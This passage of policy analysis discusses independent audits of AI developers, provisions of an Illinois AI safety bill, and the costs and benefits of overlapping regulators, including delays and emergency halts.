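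Independent auditors mainly check developers, but a published audit also makes the overseer easier to judge. If the auditor finds serious faults and the agency does nothing, voters and legislators can ask why. If the agency blocks a company that has just passed its audit, a court can consider the audit as evidence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by one chamber, forbids a developer and its auditor to hold a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. It can also redact the public report. The audit checks compliance with the law and with the company's own framework, which may be weak.

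Of these remedies, only overlapping regulators can replace an overseer that has stopped working. The same version of the Illinois bill has a useful way to limit the duplication. If a federal law is at least as strict on incident reports and audits, a developer can satisfy Illinois by complying with the federal law, so companies would follow one set of rules most of the time. But failing to meet the federal standard also violates Illinois law, so the state's attorney general could act even if federal officials refused to. If Congress weakened the federal law, Illinois would stop accepting it and the state's own duties would apply again.

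This backup doesn't cover the government's own AI. Illinois counts only nongovernmental organizations as developers, and both Illinois and New York exclude lawful federal activity from the catastrophic risks their laws address. If the federal government built AGI itself, state regulators could do very little about it.

Having several regulators can also delay decisions. Three 60-day reviews take two months if the agencies work at once and six if each waits for the one before. Each agency may also look less carefully because it expects the others to find any problem, which would make the overlap much less useful than the earlier calculation suggests. And if any regulator can stop a model indefinitely, a developer has to satisfy the most hostile one. A law could let one regulator order a brief halt but require approval from a second regulator or a court to extend it. A single official could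 then respond quickly to an emergency but would find it harder to keep a company closed.
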